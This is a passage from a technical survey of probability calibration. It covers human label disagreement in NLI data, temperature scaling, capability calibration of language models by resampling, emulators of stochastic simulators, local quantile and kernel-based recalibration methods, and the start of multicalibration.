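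Suppose an analyst draws two outcomes at each of 10,000 random inputs, and a model correctly states 50% for all of them. The estimated mean squared gap between the stated and true probabilities has a standard error of 0.0025, so the analyst could typically be 95% confident that the true value is below about 0.004. By Markov's inequality, the stated probability is then off by 0.2 or more for at most about a tenth of inputs. Identifying those inputs would take many more draws at each one.

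### Many people labelling the same item

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about the answer. One item in ChaosNLI, a data set with 100 votes per item, pairs a description of a woman making a design on a loom with the statement that she is sewing. Thirty-five voters thought the description implied the statement, 34 thought it contradicted the statement and 31 chose neither.

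Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the majority label, which analysts usually treat as the truth, is the wrong target when people disagree about an item. They require the probability a model gives each label to equal the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick that label for that item. This is individual calibration, with a human judgement as the outcome.

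They tested RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify such pairs, on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The last column of the table shows results for a forecaster that reports the exact vote shares.

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
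|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean distance from the vote distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Share of items with all labels in the right order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions with similar confidence. By this measure the exact vote shares are the worst forecast of the three. Their top label always matches the majority, so accuracy is 100%, but their average confidence is about 75%.

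The distance in the third row is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated probabilities and the vote shares. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the expected calibration error but reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Sampling error cannot explain much of the remaining distance, since a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average no more than about 0.06 with 100 votes. Scaling made the worst errors rarer, but it also made almost exact predictions rarer, and the model went from being more certain than the voters to less certain. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data.

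To set a realistic standard, they drew 20 votes per item and used the vote shares as a forecast. Two such forecasts had almost identical distributions of errors, and both versions of RoBERTa had far more large errors than either. The 20 votes were among the 100 used for checking, which gave these forecasts a small advantage.

This distance is a poor choice when each item has few votes. With one vote per item, it equals one minus the probability given to the chosen label, so a forecaster minimizes its expected value by putting all the probability on the most common label. Squared distance avoids this problem because sampling error adds the same amount to every forecast's expected score.

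### Fitting a correction to the votes

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a model's probabilities with majority labels can make them worse. In its simplest example, annotators agree about two clusters of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the expected calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against a randomly chosen annotator's label from 6.26% to 9.64%.

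Fitting the temperature to the votes themselves works much better, and one random vote per item is enough. The figures below are errors against labels from randomly chosen annotators. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with about 51 labels each.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| One random vote per item | 2.8% | 1.5% |
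| Full vote distribution | 3.2% | 1.5% |

A single vote gives little information about its own item. One vote per item can still be enough for temperature scaling, because the method estimates only one number from the whole data set and randomly drawn votes match the true vote proportions on average.

These errors are still computed from bins of predictions with similar confidence, so they test consistency and can miss grouping loss. Tao and colleagues also measured, for each item, the gap between the confidence in the top label and that label's share of the votes. On ChaosNLI, after scaling with majority labels, this gap averaged 19 to 25 points depending on how much people disagreed, about twice the binned error. Fitting RoBERTa-Large's temperature to the full vote distribution cut the binned error by more than two thirds but improved the Brier score only from 0.537 to 0.520, so most of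 the error at individual items probably remained. Two other experiments used skin images with simulated annotators. Their votes depended only on the diagnosis, so these experiments cannot show whether probabilities are right for individual images.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a model on ChaosNLI vote shares calculated from between three and 100 votes per item. Ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the available improvement in matching the vote distributions, but learning which items divide people took more. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the voters' disagreement leveled off at 20 to 50 votes and reached 0.64 with all 100. With label smoothing, which moves the same amount of probability away from the majority label on every item, the correlation never exceeded 0.49. The conclusions held when Kohli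 checked the models against 20 voters whose votes were not used in training.

Most data sets have far fewer votes, so sampling error can dominate the results. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments, each judged by five people for its severity as cyberbullying. They estimate by simulation that even a perfect forecaster would have a squared distance of 0.069 from the observed labels. The distance for a model trained on majority labels was 0.294, which fell to 0.144 after a correction fitted to the label distributions. Sampling error could therefore account for nearly half of the remaining distance.

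Even after correction, model uncertainty barely helped identify the comments that people disagreed about. Given one contested comment and one clear one, uncertainty would be higher for the contested one only about 54% of the time.

### When annotators do not share one distribution

Baan and colleagues acknowledge that using a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification. Bisharat and colleagues compared men's and women's labels in EPIC, a data set of possibly ironic texts that records each annotator's gender. Men called 32% of texts ironic and women 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of texts. Some of these differences would arise by chance because the majorities rest on few votes. Training on the full label distribution slightly improved how well predictions matched both groups' labels, but they still matched women's labels less well than men's, by about the same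 margin as before.

A model that gives one distribution per text cannot match both groups when they really differ, just as a single stroke risk could not fit both carriers and non-carriers of the gene variant in the earlier example. More votes from the same pool would only measure the pooled shares more precisely, and would not remove the effect of careless annotators.

### Asking a language model the same question again

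Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets for a stated confidence. Response calibration compares the confidence with whether one particular answer is correct, while capability calibration compares it with μ(x), the probability that a new answer from the model to question x would be correct. Perfect capability calibration means stating μ(x) for every question, which is individual calibration with the question as the input and correctness as the outcome.

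If the confidence depends only on the question, the first step in splitting the Brier score also relates these two squared-error losses:

expected response loss = capability loss + average of μ(x)(1 − μ(x)).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. A confidence of 0.7 has a capability loss of zero and an expected response loss of 0.21. A confidence of 0.9 has losses of 0.04 and 0.25. The response loss is 0.21 higher in both cases, so 0.7 is the better confidence under both losses. The ideal changes if the confidence can also depend on the answer, because a perfect judge would state 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

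Yang and colleagues estimated μ(x) from 100 answers per question, for three small open models and seven data sets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. They did not subtract the sampling error from their main results. With 100 answers the correction is at most about 0.0025, and it is the same for every method, so it cannot change their ranking. They compared four ways of estimating μ(x):

- Stated confidence: the model gives a probability that it will answer the question correctly.
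- Yes or no: the model says whether it can answer, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the confidence.
- Probe: a linear model, trained on other questions, predicts μ(x) from the network's internal activations.
- Consistency: the confidence is the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

The table gives the mean squared gaps for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The second row is approximate and follows from each model's average accuracy and its score for random confidence.

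| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Average accuracy, stated for every question | about 0.19 | about 0.19 | about 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic correction | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Yes or no | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Yes or no, isotonic correction | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
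| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Consistency | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

Random confidence is an easy baseline to beat. Stating the average accuracy for every question is a better baseline for testing whether a method distinguishes between questions, and the uncorrected stated confidence of Olmo and Qwen does not beat it. The probe did well for all three models and takes less compute than generating a single word, while consistency requires generating 20 full answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stating the average accuracy would score about 0.13 for each model. The probe scored 0.107 for Olmo but 0.157 for Qwen.

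A method can also score low because almost all the questions are too hard for the model. Olmo answers 1.9% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, so stating zero confidence every time would score at most 0.019. The probe scored 0.013, while consistency scored 0.114 because it gives high confidence whenever the model repeats the same wrong answer.

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar questions. One probe was trained on gpt-oss-20b's answers to school mathematics problems, and 96% of those answers were correct. On SimpleQA, where the model's accuracy is 4%, the probe scored 0.863, which is far worse than random confidence would score.

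Capability calibration is useful for deciding how many attempts to allow. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with μ = 0.3 has a 76% chance of success in four attempts. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, predicting Qwen's success in 64 attempts from the probe gave a mean squared error of 0.013, while using the correctness of one sampled answer as the confidence gave 0.154. In a preliminary analysis, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same definition of capability calibration to models that process audio.

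### What resampling a model leaves out

Resampling measures the randomness in a model's answers, which is different from uncertainty about the world. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times shows no randomness, and its μ is zero. Grading the responses also requires knowing the right answer, so nobody can measure μ directly for a question that is still open.

The frequency of an answer can still be informative on average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled answers repeatedly and grouped those with the same meaning. When models trained only to predict text replied in a word or a sentence, the share of samples giving the most common answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy. Among questions where the share was 70%, the answer was right about 70% of the time. This did not hold reliably for models later trained to follow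 instructions, or when models reasoned step by step before answering.

Even a good match holds only over many questions. For a single question with a fixed answer, the most common reply is either right or wrong. Methods that guarantee the accuracy of a model's factual claims, covered in a later section, also rely on groups of cases.

### Simulations with a known distribution

When analysts generate data from a formula, they know the conditional distribution exactly, so the earlier test of coverage checks could compare each estimate with the true miscoverage. Many scientific simulations have no such formula for their output, but they can be run again.

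*MF-GLaM* (Giannoukou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators whose output varies even when the input is fixed, because it also depends on factors that the input leaves out, such as a material's microstructure. Repeated runs at the same input reveal the output distribution, but each run can require a lot of computation. Researchers therefore build emulators, statistical models that predict this distribution at any input with much less computation. *MF-GLaM* represents the distribution with four parameters that vary with the input. Like the method in *Emulation of stochastic simulators using generalized lambda models* (2020), it can estimate these parameters from single runs at different inputs.

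Repeated runs can then test the emulator at a single input. For each output, the analyst computes U, the fraction of the emulator's forecast distribution that lies below it, and checks whether the values of U are uniform between 0 and 1. If the output is continuous and the forecast is exactly right, the largest gap between the cumulative curve of U and the diagonal exceeds about 1.36/√k in 5% of samples of k runs. This threshold is 0.136 for 100 runs and 0.014 for 10,000. *A spectral surrogate model for stochastic simulators computed from trajectory samples* (2022) makes a similar comparison by plotting 10,000 outputs from a simulator against 10,000 from its emulator.

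*Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) uses repeated runs to check an emulator's mean and variance separately at each test input, and recommends at least ten test inputs per input dimension. Five dimensions would therefore need at least 50 test inputs, or 5,000 runs at 100 runs per input. The paper acknowledges that validation is difficult without plenty of data. Fifty inputs would still leave large gaps, and trusting the emulator between the test inputs requires assuming that its errors change smoothly.

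A good result shows only that the emulator reproduces the simulator. *MF-GLaM* includes an earthquake application, but nobody can rerun real earthquakes to check whether such a simulator gives the right distribution for real buildings.

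## Estimating uncertainty from similar inputs

When each input occurs only once, an analyst can estimate its uncertainty from the outcomes of similar inputs, such as those recorded for 200 patients who closely resemble a new one. This assumes that the conditional distribution of outcomes changes gradually as the input changes, which data alone cannot confirm. If the assumption holds, the estimate can approach the right uncertainty for individual inputs as well as on average.

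### Quantiles of nearby errors

The method of Liu and colleagues combines any regression model with the errors it makes near the input in question. To estimate the 90% quantile of the outcome at x:

1. Fit the regression model to part of the data.
2. For each remaining case, subtract the model's prediction from the outcome to get an error.
3. Collect the errors of the remaining cases that lie within a distance h of x.
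4. Take the 90% quantile of these errors and add it to the model's prediction at x.

The errors must come from cases the model did not train on, because a flexible model overfits its training data and makes unusually small errors there. Split conformal prediction also holds out data, but it uses all the held-out errors for every input. Using only nearby errors lets the margin vary with x but gives up the finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage.

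The window h controls how local the estimate is. In the earlier example, X is uniform on [0, 1] and Y is uniform on [0, x]. The table shows the results at x = 1 with 1,000 held-out errors, assuming that the regression model has found the correct mean, x/2. The outcome is less uncertain at every neighbour of this input, so using their errors makes the estimate too low.

| Window (h) | Errors in the window | Average coverage at x = 1 (target 90%) | Typical sampling error |
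|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 90% | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 88% | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 500 | 79% | 1 point |
| 1 | 1,000 | 72% | 1 point |

A narrow window has almost no bias but rests on few errors. A wide one gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity.

### The rate of convergence

The convergence proof by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rests on three assumptions about q(x), the true quantile of the error at x:

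- Lipschitz condition: |q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs, so the quantile changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- Boundedness: q(x) always lies between −M and M.
- Density: at every input, the error has a probability density of at least p within a distance r of q(x).

The density assumption ensures that the quantile can be estimated reliably from the data. If half of the errors were close to −10, half were close to +10 and none fell in between, a few extra cases on one side could move the estimated median by about 20.

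A short calculation gives the rate. Inside the window, the quantile differs from q(x) by at most Lh, so the squared bias is at most L²h². If the inputs have d features, the number of cases in the window is roughly proportional to nhᵈ, where n is the number of held-out cases, and the variance is roughly proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). Choosing h to balance the two terms gives a mean squared error of order

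L^(2d/(d+2)) × n^(−2/(d+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem confirms this rate for large enough samples.

No other method can improve on this rate in general. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube and outcomes equal a Lipschitz function plus standard normal noise. For any algorithm, some distribution of this kind makes the error shrink no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). Replacing the window with a neural network therefore cannot avoid the slower convergence that comes with many features unless the data have further structure. Without the Lipschitz condition, convergence can be slower than any rate chosen in advance, as explained earlier.

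Halving the squared error takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as much data. The table also shows how many cases it takes, on average, to find one neighbour. This number assumes that the features are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and that a case is a neighbour if every feature is within 0.1 of the input's value.

| Features | Data needed to halve the squared error | Cases needed to expect one neighbour |
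|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 25 |
| 5 | 11 times | 3,125 |
| 10 | 64 times | 9.8 million |
| 30 | 65,536 times | about 10²¹ |

Halving the squared error reduces the typical error by only 29%. Halving the typical error takes eight times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten. Statisticians call this growth in the data required the curse of dimensionality.

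### Why it helps to subtract a prediction

The rate also explains why the regression step helps. The error bound depends on the data only through Lᵈ/n, so halving L has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by 2ᵈ. In the uniform example, the 90% quantile of Y is 0.9x, which changes by 0.9 per unit of x. After the model removes the mean, the 90% quantile of the errors is 0.4x, which changes by only 0.4. With one feature, this reduction has the same effect as 2.25 times as much data, and with ten features, the same reduction in L would have the same effect as more than 3,000 times as much. If the spread of the errors is the same everywhere and the model predicts the mean perfectly, L is zero and the squared error shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, whatever the number of features.

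The regression model can also cause violations of the Lipschitz condition. The predictions of a random forest, one of the models used in the experiments, change in steps as the input varies. Subtracting them from the outcome leaves jumps in the quantile of the errors, even if the outcome's quantile is perfectly smooth.

The theorem bounds the average squared distance between the estimated and true quantiles, not the error in coverage. In the uniform example, an estimate that is 0.01 too low reduces coverage by one percentage point at x = 1 but by ten points at x = 0.1, where the outcomes are ten times as dense. The bound also applies to an average over inputs, so the error can be larger at some of them.

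### Using fewer features

An analyst can speed up convergence by measuring similarity on a smaller feature set Z. According to a proof by Liu and colleagues, this leaves the error quantiles unchanged if the error is independent of all the features once Z is known. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from ten features, but the distribution of its errors depends only on age. The analyst can then compare patients by age alone, which improves the convergence rate from n^(−1/6) to n^(−2/3).

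If the errors depend on other features too, the method is calibrated only with respect to Z. Its 90% quantile would be right among patients of each age, but coverage could be 99% for those with healthy kidneys and 81% for those without. Conditioning on more features never raises the expected pinball loss of the true quantiles, so dropping features can help only by making the quantiles easier to estimate.

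Finding a suitable Z is difficult. One option in the experiments keeps the features most strongly correlated with the outcome, but these may not predict its uncertainty. In the earlier simulation with eight features, X₁ changed the standard deviation of the outcome but left its mean at zero. Its correlation with the outcome was therefore zero, the same as for the seven irrelevant features, so this rule would choose among all eight at random. The other options are random projections of the features and the last hidden layer of a neural network trained to predict the outcome. The hidden layer has a similar weakness, because training does not directly encourage it to keep information about spread.

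### Results on real data

Liu and colleagues evaluated the method on eight small data sets from the public UCI repository, holding out 10% of each for testing. Their main measure, average calibration error, is the gap between a quantile level and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile, averaged over levels from 1% to 99%. Even perfect quantiles have a positive score because of sampling error, and the table includes the expected size of this effect. The last column gives the lowest pinball loss among the five other methods in the paper's main comparison.

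| Data set | Test cases | Average calibration error | Expected from chance | Pinball loss | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 51 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Concrete strength | 103 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.4 | 1.72 |
| Building energy | 77 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Robot arm | 819 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Ship engines | 1,193 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.00088 | 0.00064 |
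| Power plant | 957 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Wine quality | 490 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Yacht resistance | 31 | 0.096 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

On most of these data sets, average calibration was about as good as sampling error allows. Whether it used all the features or fewer, the method had or tied for the lowest average calibration error on six of the eight. But quantiles that ignore the features also do well on this measure. On the pinball loss, which is more informative about individual inputs, the method won on four data sets and lost on four. The pinball loss also depends on how well the regression model predicts, so neither measure isolates the quality of the local quantiles.

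The paper also reports a worst-group error, which is the largest average calibration error in any of several random subsamples of the test data. The method was again best or tied on six data sets. On the power plant data, it scored 0.053 with fewer features, against 0.060 for the best of the five other methods. Like the random groups that Pernot tried and abandoned, these subsamples could easily miss a failure confined to one kind of input, such as older patients.

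The medical-spending data are a harder test. They come from three panels of a US survey, each with 15,000 to 18,000 cases and 139 features. The researchers reduced the features to 30. The table gives the range of results over the three panels. Conformalized quantile regression, which a later section describes, trains a model on the pinball loss and then adjusts its intervals.

| Method | Average calibration error | Worst random subsample | Pinball loss |
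|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby errors, random projection | 0.005–0.024 | 0.033–0.062 | 3.0–3.5 |
| Nearby errors, hidden layer | 0.006–0.009 | 0.040–0.041 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.046–0.050 | 0.061–0.079 | 2.4–2.5 |

Both versions of the method were well calibrated on average, but the version based on a random projection had a clearly higher pinball loss. The version based on the hidden layer did about as well as conformalized quantile regression.

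Liu and colleagues did not observe the curse of dimensionality in their experiments and suggest that subtracting the prediction reduced L enough to avoid it. Alternatively, their calibration measures may have missed it. They chose the window by trying several values, and with 30 features a usable window may have to include a large share of the cases. Such a window gives good average calibration but does little to separate one kind of patient from another.

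### Local calibration error for classifiers

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, measure whether this confidence is right among similar inputs. Their local calibration error at x compares confidence with accuracy among cases that are close to x in two ways. They must fall in the same confidence bin, such as 80% to 87%, and they count for more if their features are similar. If sᵢ is the confidence for case i, and aᵢ is 1 when the top label is correct and 0 otherwise, the error is

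|Σ k(x, xᵢ)(sᵢ − aᵢ)| / Σ k(x, xᵢ),

where both sums run over the cases in the same bin as x. The kernel k(x, xᵢ) equals exp(−D/γ), where D is the average absolute difference between the two inputs' features and γ is the bandwidth. For photographs, the features come from the hidden layer of a pretrained network, usually after a further reduction to between two and 50 numbers.

If γ is very large, every case in the bin counts equally, and the result is the ordinary calibration error of the bin. If γ is very small, only the nearest case counts.

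A sample size of order d/(α⁴ε²) is enough to estimate the measure accurately at every input, where ε is the allowed error and α is the smallest average kernel weight at any input, counting only cases in the same bin. The curse of dimensionality usually still applies, even though d enters the formula only as a multiple, because α usually falls rapidly as the number of features grows and fewer cases are close on all of them. Halving α requires 16 times the data. The guarantee concerns the smoothed error, not the error at x itself. Like the congruence error, the smoothed error can be close to zero in a frozen population even if the confidence is wrong everywhere.

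Luo and colleagues computed the measure for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. In the confidence bin with the best overall calibration, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.006, but the local error averaged 0.041. They conclude that the model is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, and that these errors cancel in the bin's average. Some of the difference must be sampling error, which doesn't cancel in the local measure because it takes absolute values. If the kernel effectively averaged over 100 cases with 50% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average local error of about 0.04. Even errors due to chance alone would form clusters on a map, because neighbouring estimates use many of the same cases.

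### Correcting confidence locally

LoRe (local recalibration) replaces the confidence at x with the kernel-weighted accuracy of the cases in the same bin. In the earlier example, the model gives every patient 80%, though half have a true probability of 95% and half have 65%. If the kernel gives patients of the same type a weight of 1 and patients of the other type a weight of 0.1, the corrected confidence is (0.95 + 0.1 × 0.65)/1.1, or about 92%, for the first type and about 68% for the second. Histogram binning would leave both at 80%, because it assigns every case in a bin the bin's overall accuracy.

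Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on sensitive groups without giving it any information about those groups. The table gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy across all groups and confidence bins, averaged over repeated training runs. One task is to predict whether a US neighbourhood has a high crime rate, with neighbourhoods grouped by their largest racial group. The other is to predict hair colour from photographs, grouped by hair type.

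| Correction | Neighbourhood crime | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.407 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Histogram binning | 0.515 | 0.218 |
| Histogram binning within each group | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| LoRe | 0.351 | 0.165 |

LoRe did better than corrections fitted separately to each group, probably because those had few cases to learn from. The remaining gap on the crime task was large, at 0.351, but even a perfectly calibrated model would have a largest gap well above zero there, because five groups and five confidence bins divide the 500 test neighbourhoods into as many as 25 small cells. Over four tasks, LoRe reduced the worst gap by an average of 50% compared with no correction, and by 24% compared with the best correction that ignored the features.

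The results on ImageNet are weaker than the maps of local error suggest. LoRe lowered the Brier score from 40.64 to 40.58, while histogram binning, which does not use the features, lowered it to 40.59. If similar photographs shared large errors, correcting them should have improved the score much more. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had likewise found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The features seemed to help on the hair colour task, where LoRe lowered the Brier score from 0.641 to as little as 0.606, and histogram binning lowered it to 0.614.

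In a simulated decision task on ImageNet, a system could classify an image or return "unsure" for a small penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times as large, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. Decisions based on LoRe's confidence also had the best results of the methods tested over a wide range of penalty ratios.

### From the top label to all labels

A model's confidence in its top label may be right while its probabilities for the other labels are wrong. Those other probabilities can matter: a doctor may need to know how likely a rare transitional stage of cancer is, even when an early stage is more likely. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the full list of predicted probabilities at each input to match the kernel-weighted label frequencies at nearby inputs,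 to within a tolerance ε.

This definition compares the prediction at x alone with an average of outcomes around x, whereas local calibration error averages both predictions and outcomes. The difference matters when the bandwidth is wide. Suppose the true probability of a yes rises steadily from 20% to 80% across the inputs, and the model predicts it perfectly. With a very wide kernel, the average of outcomes is 50% everywhere, so the model is off by up to 30 points under this definition but has a local calibration error of zero. Smoothing only the outcomes can therefore make correct predictions look wrong, while smoothing the predictions too can hide incorrect ones. In theory, both problems disappear only in the limit, as the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough for the number of cases in each neighbourhood to keep growing.

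The proposed correction, LoCal Nets, is a small network that takes the features of a finished classifier and produces both a new set of features and new probabilities. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

- the Jensen–Shannon distance between the new probabilities and the local label frequencies. This distance is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it is zero only when they are equal.
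- a penalty that is high when the local frequencies at a case give little weight to its actual label. It draws cases with the same label together in the new feature space.

The network therefore learns which inputs to treat as similar. After training, it makes predictions without looking up neighbours, unlike LoRe and KCal. KCal, an earlier method, also learns new features but uses the kernel average itself as the prediction.

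On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average local calibration error was 0.0079 for LoCal Nets and 0.0086 for the better of two versions of KCal. On TissueMNIST, a set of cell images, the figures were 0.0144 and 0.0165. LoCal Nets' largest local error on the TissueMNIST test set was still 0.73, slightly worse than KCal's 0.69. The maximum of about 82,500 noisy estimates would be high even for a good model, so it is a poor measure of the error on the worst input.

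The changes in accuracy and log loss do not depend on the kernel. LoCal Nets raised accuracy on TissueMNIST from 60.3% to 63.0% and had the lowest log loss, a proper score, on two of the three data sets. On CIFAR-10, Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts the probabilities without using the features, had a lower log loss (0.332) than LoCal Nets (0.347).

### Reshaping whole distributions

For models that forecast a full distribution, the uniform check provides a way to borrow from similar inputs. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards instance-wise calibration*, call their framework LADaR, short for local amortized diagnostics and reshaping, and their algorithm Cal-PIT. It starts with a finished forecast F(y; x) and a set of cases with known outcomes, and estimates how the position U = F(Y; x) is distributed at each input:

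1. Compute U for every case.
2. Pair each case with several levels c, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and record whether U ≤ c.
3. Train a neural network to predict the answer from x and c. Its output, r(c; x), estimates P(U ≤ c | X = x).

If the forecast at x is right, r(c; x) = c for every c. If not, plotting r against c shows how the forecast is wrong. A curve above the diagonal means outcomes tend to be lower than the forecast, and an S-shaped curve means the forecast is too wide or too narrow.

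The same function r can correct the forecast by replacing F(y; x), the forecast probability of an outcome of y or less, with r(F(y; x); x). Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 8 mmHg or less, but r(0.3; x) = 0.5, meaning that about half of the outcomes for such patients lie in the lowest 30% of their forecasts. The corrected probability is then 50%. If r is exact, the corrected forecast is the true distribution of the outcome Y, because F(Y; x) ≤ F(y; x) exactly when Y ≤ y.

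The correction can turn a forecast with one peak into one with two, but it cannot put probability on outcomes that the starting forecast rules out. The starting forecast must therefore give some probability to every outcome that can occur, and the distributions must be continuous. Dey and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the corrected probabilities is at most a constant times the mean squared error of r. The method therefore relies on assumptions about r, which a network can learn only if it varies with x in a sufficiently regular way. A good starting forecast makes r easier to learn, just as a good regression model helps the method based on nearby errors.

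The main application is estimating the distances of galaxies from redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light as space expands. Measuring redshift precisely takes too long for billions of galaxies, so large surveys infer it from brightness in a few colours. Two very different redshifts can produce nearly the same colours, in which case the correct distribution over redshift has two peaks.

Dey and colleagues used simulated data from an earlier competition, with about 44,000 galaxies for training and 400,000 for testing. They started from the forecasts of a method called GPz, which always have a single peak, and mixed in the overall redshift distribution with a weight of 10% so that no plausible value was ruled out. The score below estimates the average squared distance between the forecast and true densities, apart from a constant that is the same for every method, so lower scores are better.

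| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall distribution, the same for every galaxy | −0.83 |
| GPz | −9.93 |
| FlexZBoost, the best method in the competition | −10.60 |
| GPz corrected by Cal-PIT | −10.80 |

The improvement over GPz is large, and FlexZBoost is a demanding comparison because it was designed to minimize this score. The score measures overall forecast quality, so it does not show how much of the gain came from calibration. The researchers fitted the correction to the same competition training set that GPz had used, rather than to new cases. This could have made GPz's forecasts look better calibrated than they were, but the final comparison used separate test galaxies.

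They also state that Cal-PIT guarantees proper calibration. The theorems support this only if r is accurate, which they cannot check for individual galaxies whose true distributions are unknown. For four galaxies, they compare the corrected forecast with the redshifts of other galaxies of similar brightness and colour. The shapes agree, including the double peaks, but this check again depends on what counts as similar.

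### The choice of distance and bandwidth

The units of measurement can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose one patient is 60 years old with a cholesterol level of 5 mmol/L, a second is 50 with the same cholesterol, and a third is 60 with a level of 6 mmol/L. If the distance uses these numbers directly, the third patient is closer to the first, because they differ by 1 rather than 10. If cholesterol is measured in mg/dL instead, that difference of 1 becomes about 39, and the second patient is closer. Standardizing the features removes the dependence on units, but it gives a typical difference in age the same weight as a typical difference in cholesterol.

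A distance can also leave out differences between inputs that affect the outcome. Barbera and colleagues describe two regions of inputs with the same density of cases and the same predicted probability, 60%, but true frequencies of 55% and 65%. A method that compares cases by confidence and density treats the regions as one and leaves both predictions at 60%.

In the medical-spending results, replacing the hidden-layer features with random projections raised the pinball loss by a quarter to a third, although both versions were well calibrated on average. LoRe was less sensitive to the choice of features. When Luo and colleagues fitted it with features from one image network and evaluated it with features from another, it still had the lowest local error over a wide range of bandwidths. However, this is only a partial test, because networks trained to recognize the same kinds of object may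 share blind spots.

Bandwidth has an equally strong effect. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest local calibration error falls from 1 at very small bandwidths to the worst bin's ordinary calibration error at very large ones. A local calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without its kernel and bandwidth, and scores from papers that use different ones are not comparable. Luo and colleagues chose an intermediate bandwidth from the curve of error against bandwidth. Barbera and colleagues used the smallest bandwidth that let training on CIFAR-10 converge reliably, and kept it for the other data sets. Cal-PIT has no explicit bandwidth, but network size and training length determine how quickly r can change between inputs.

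A proper score on fresh data is a better way to choose the distance and bandwidth. Average calibration cannot guide this choice, because even a window that includes every input can achieve it. In the uniform example, using all the errors at every input gives 90% coverage overall but a mean pinball loss of 0.031, compared with 0.023 for the correct quantile. However, the score can rank only the distances and bandwidths that the analyst tries. If all of them omit a feature that affects the uncertainty, even the best one will average over inputs that should have different margins.

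## Calibrating over many overlapping groups

Local methods need a measure of similarity between inputs, and the amount of data they need grows rapidly with the number of features. Multicalibration instead needs a collection of groups, and it requires predictions to be calibrated in all of them at once, even if there are millions of overlapping groups, such as all those defined by combinations of four features.

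*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. These probabilities are calibrated for the community but harm the members who would almost certainly repay. If some rule in the lender's chosen class can pick out those members, multicalibration requires the probabilities to be calibrated for them too.

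Let p(x) be the stated probability of a yes at input x, and let Y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A predictor is exactly multicalibrated if

E(Y | X ∈ S, p(X) = v) = v

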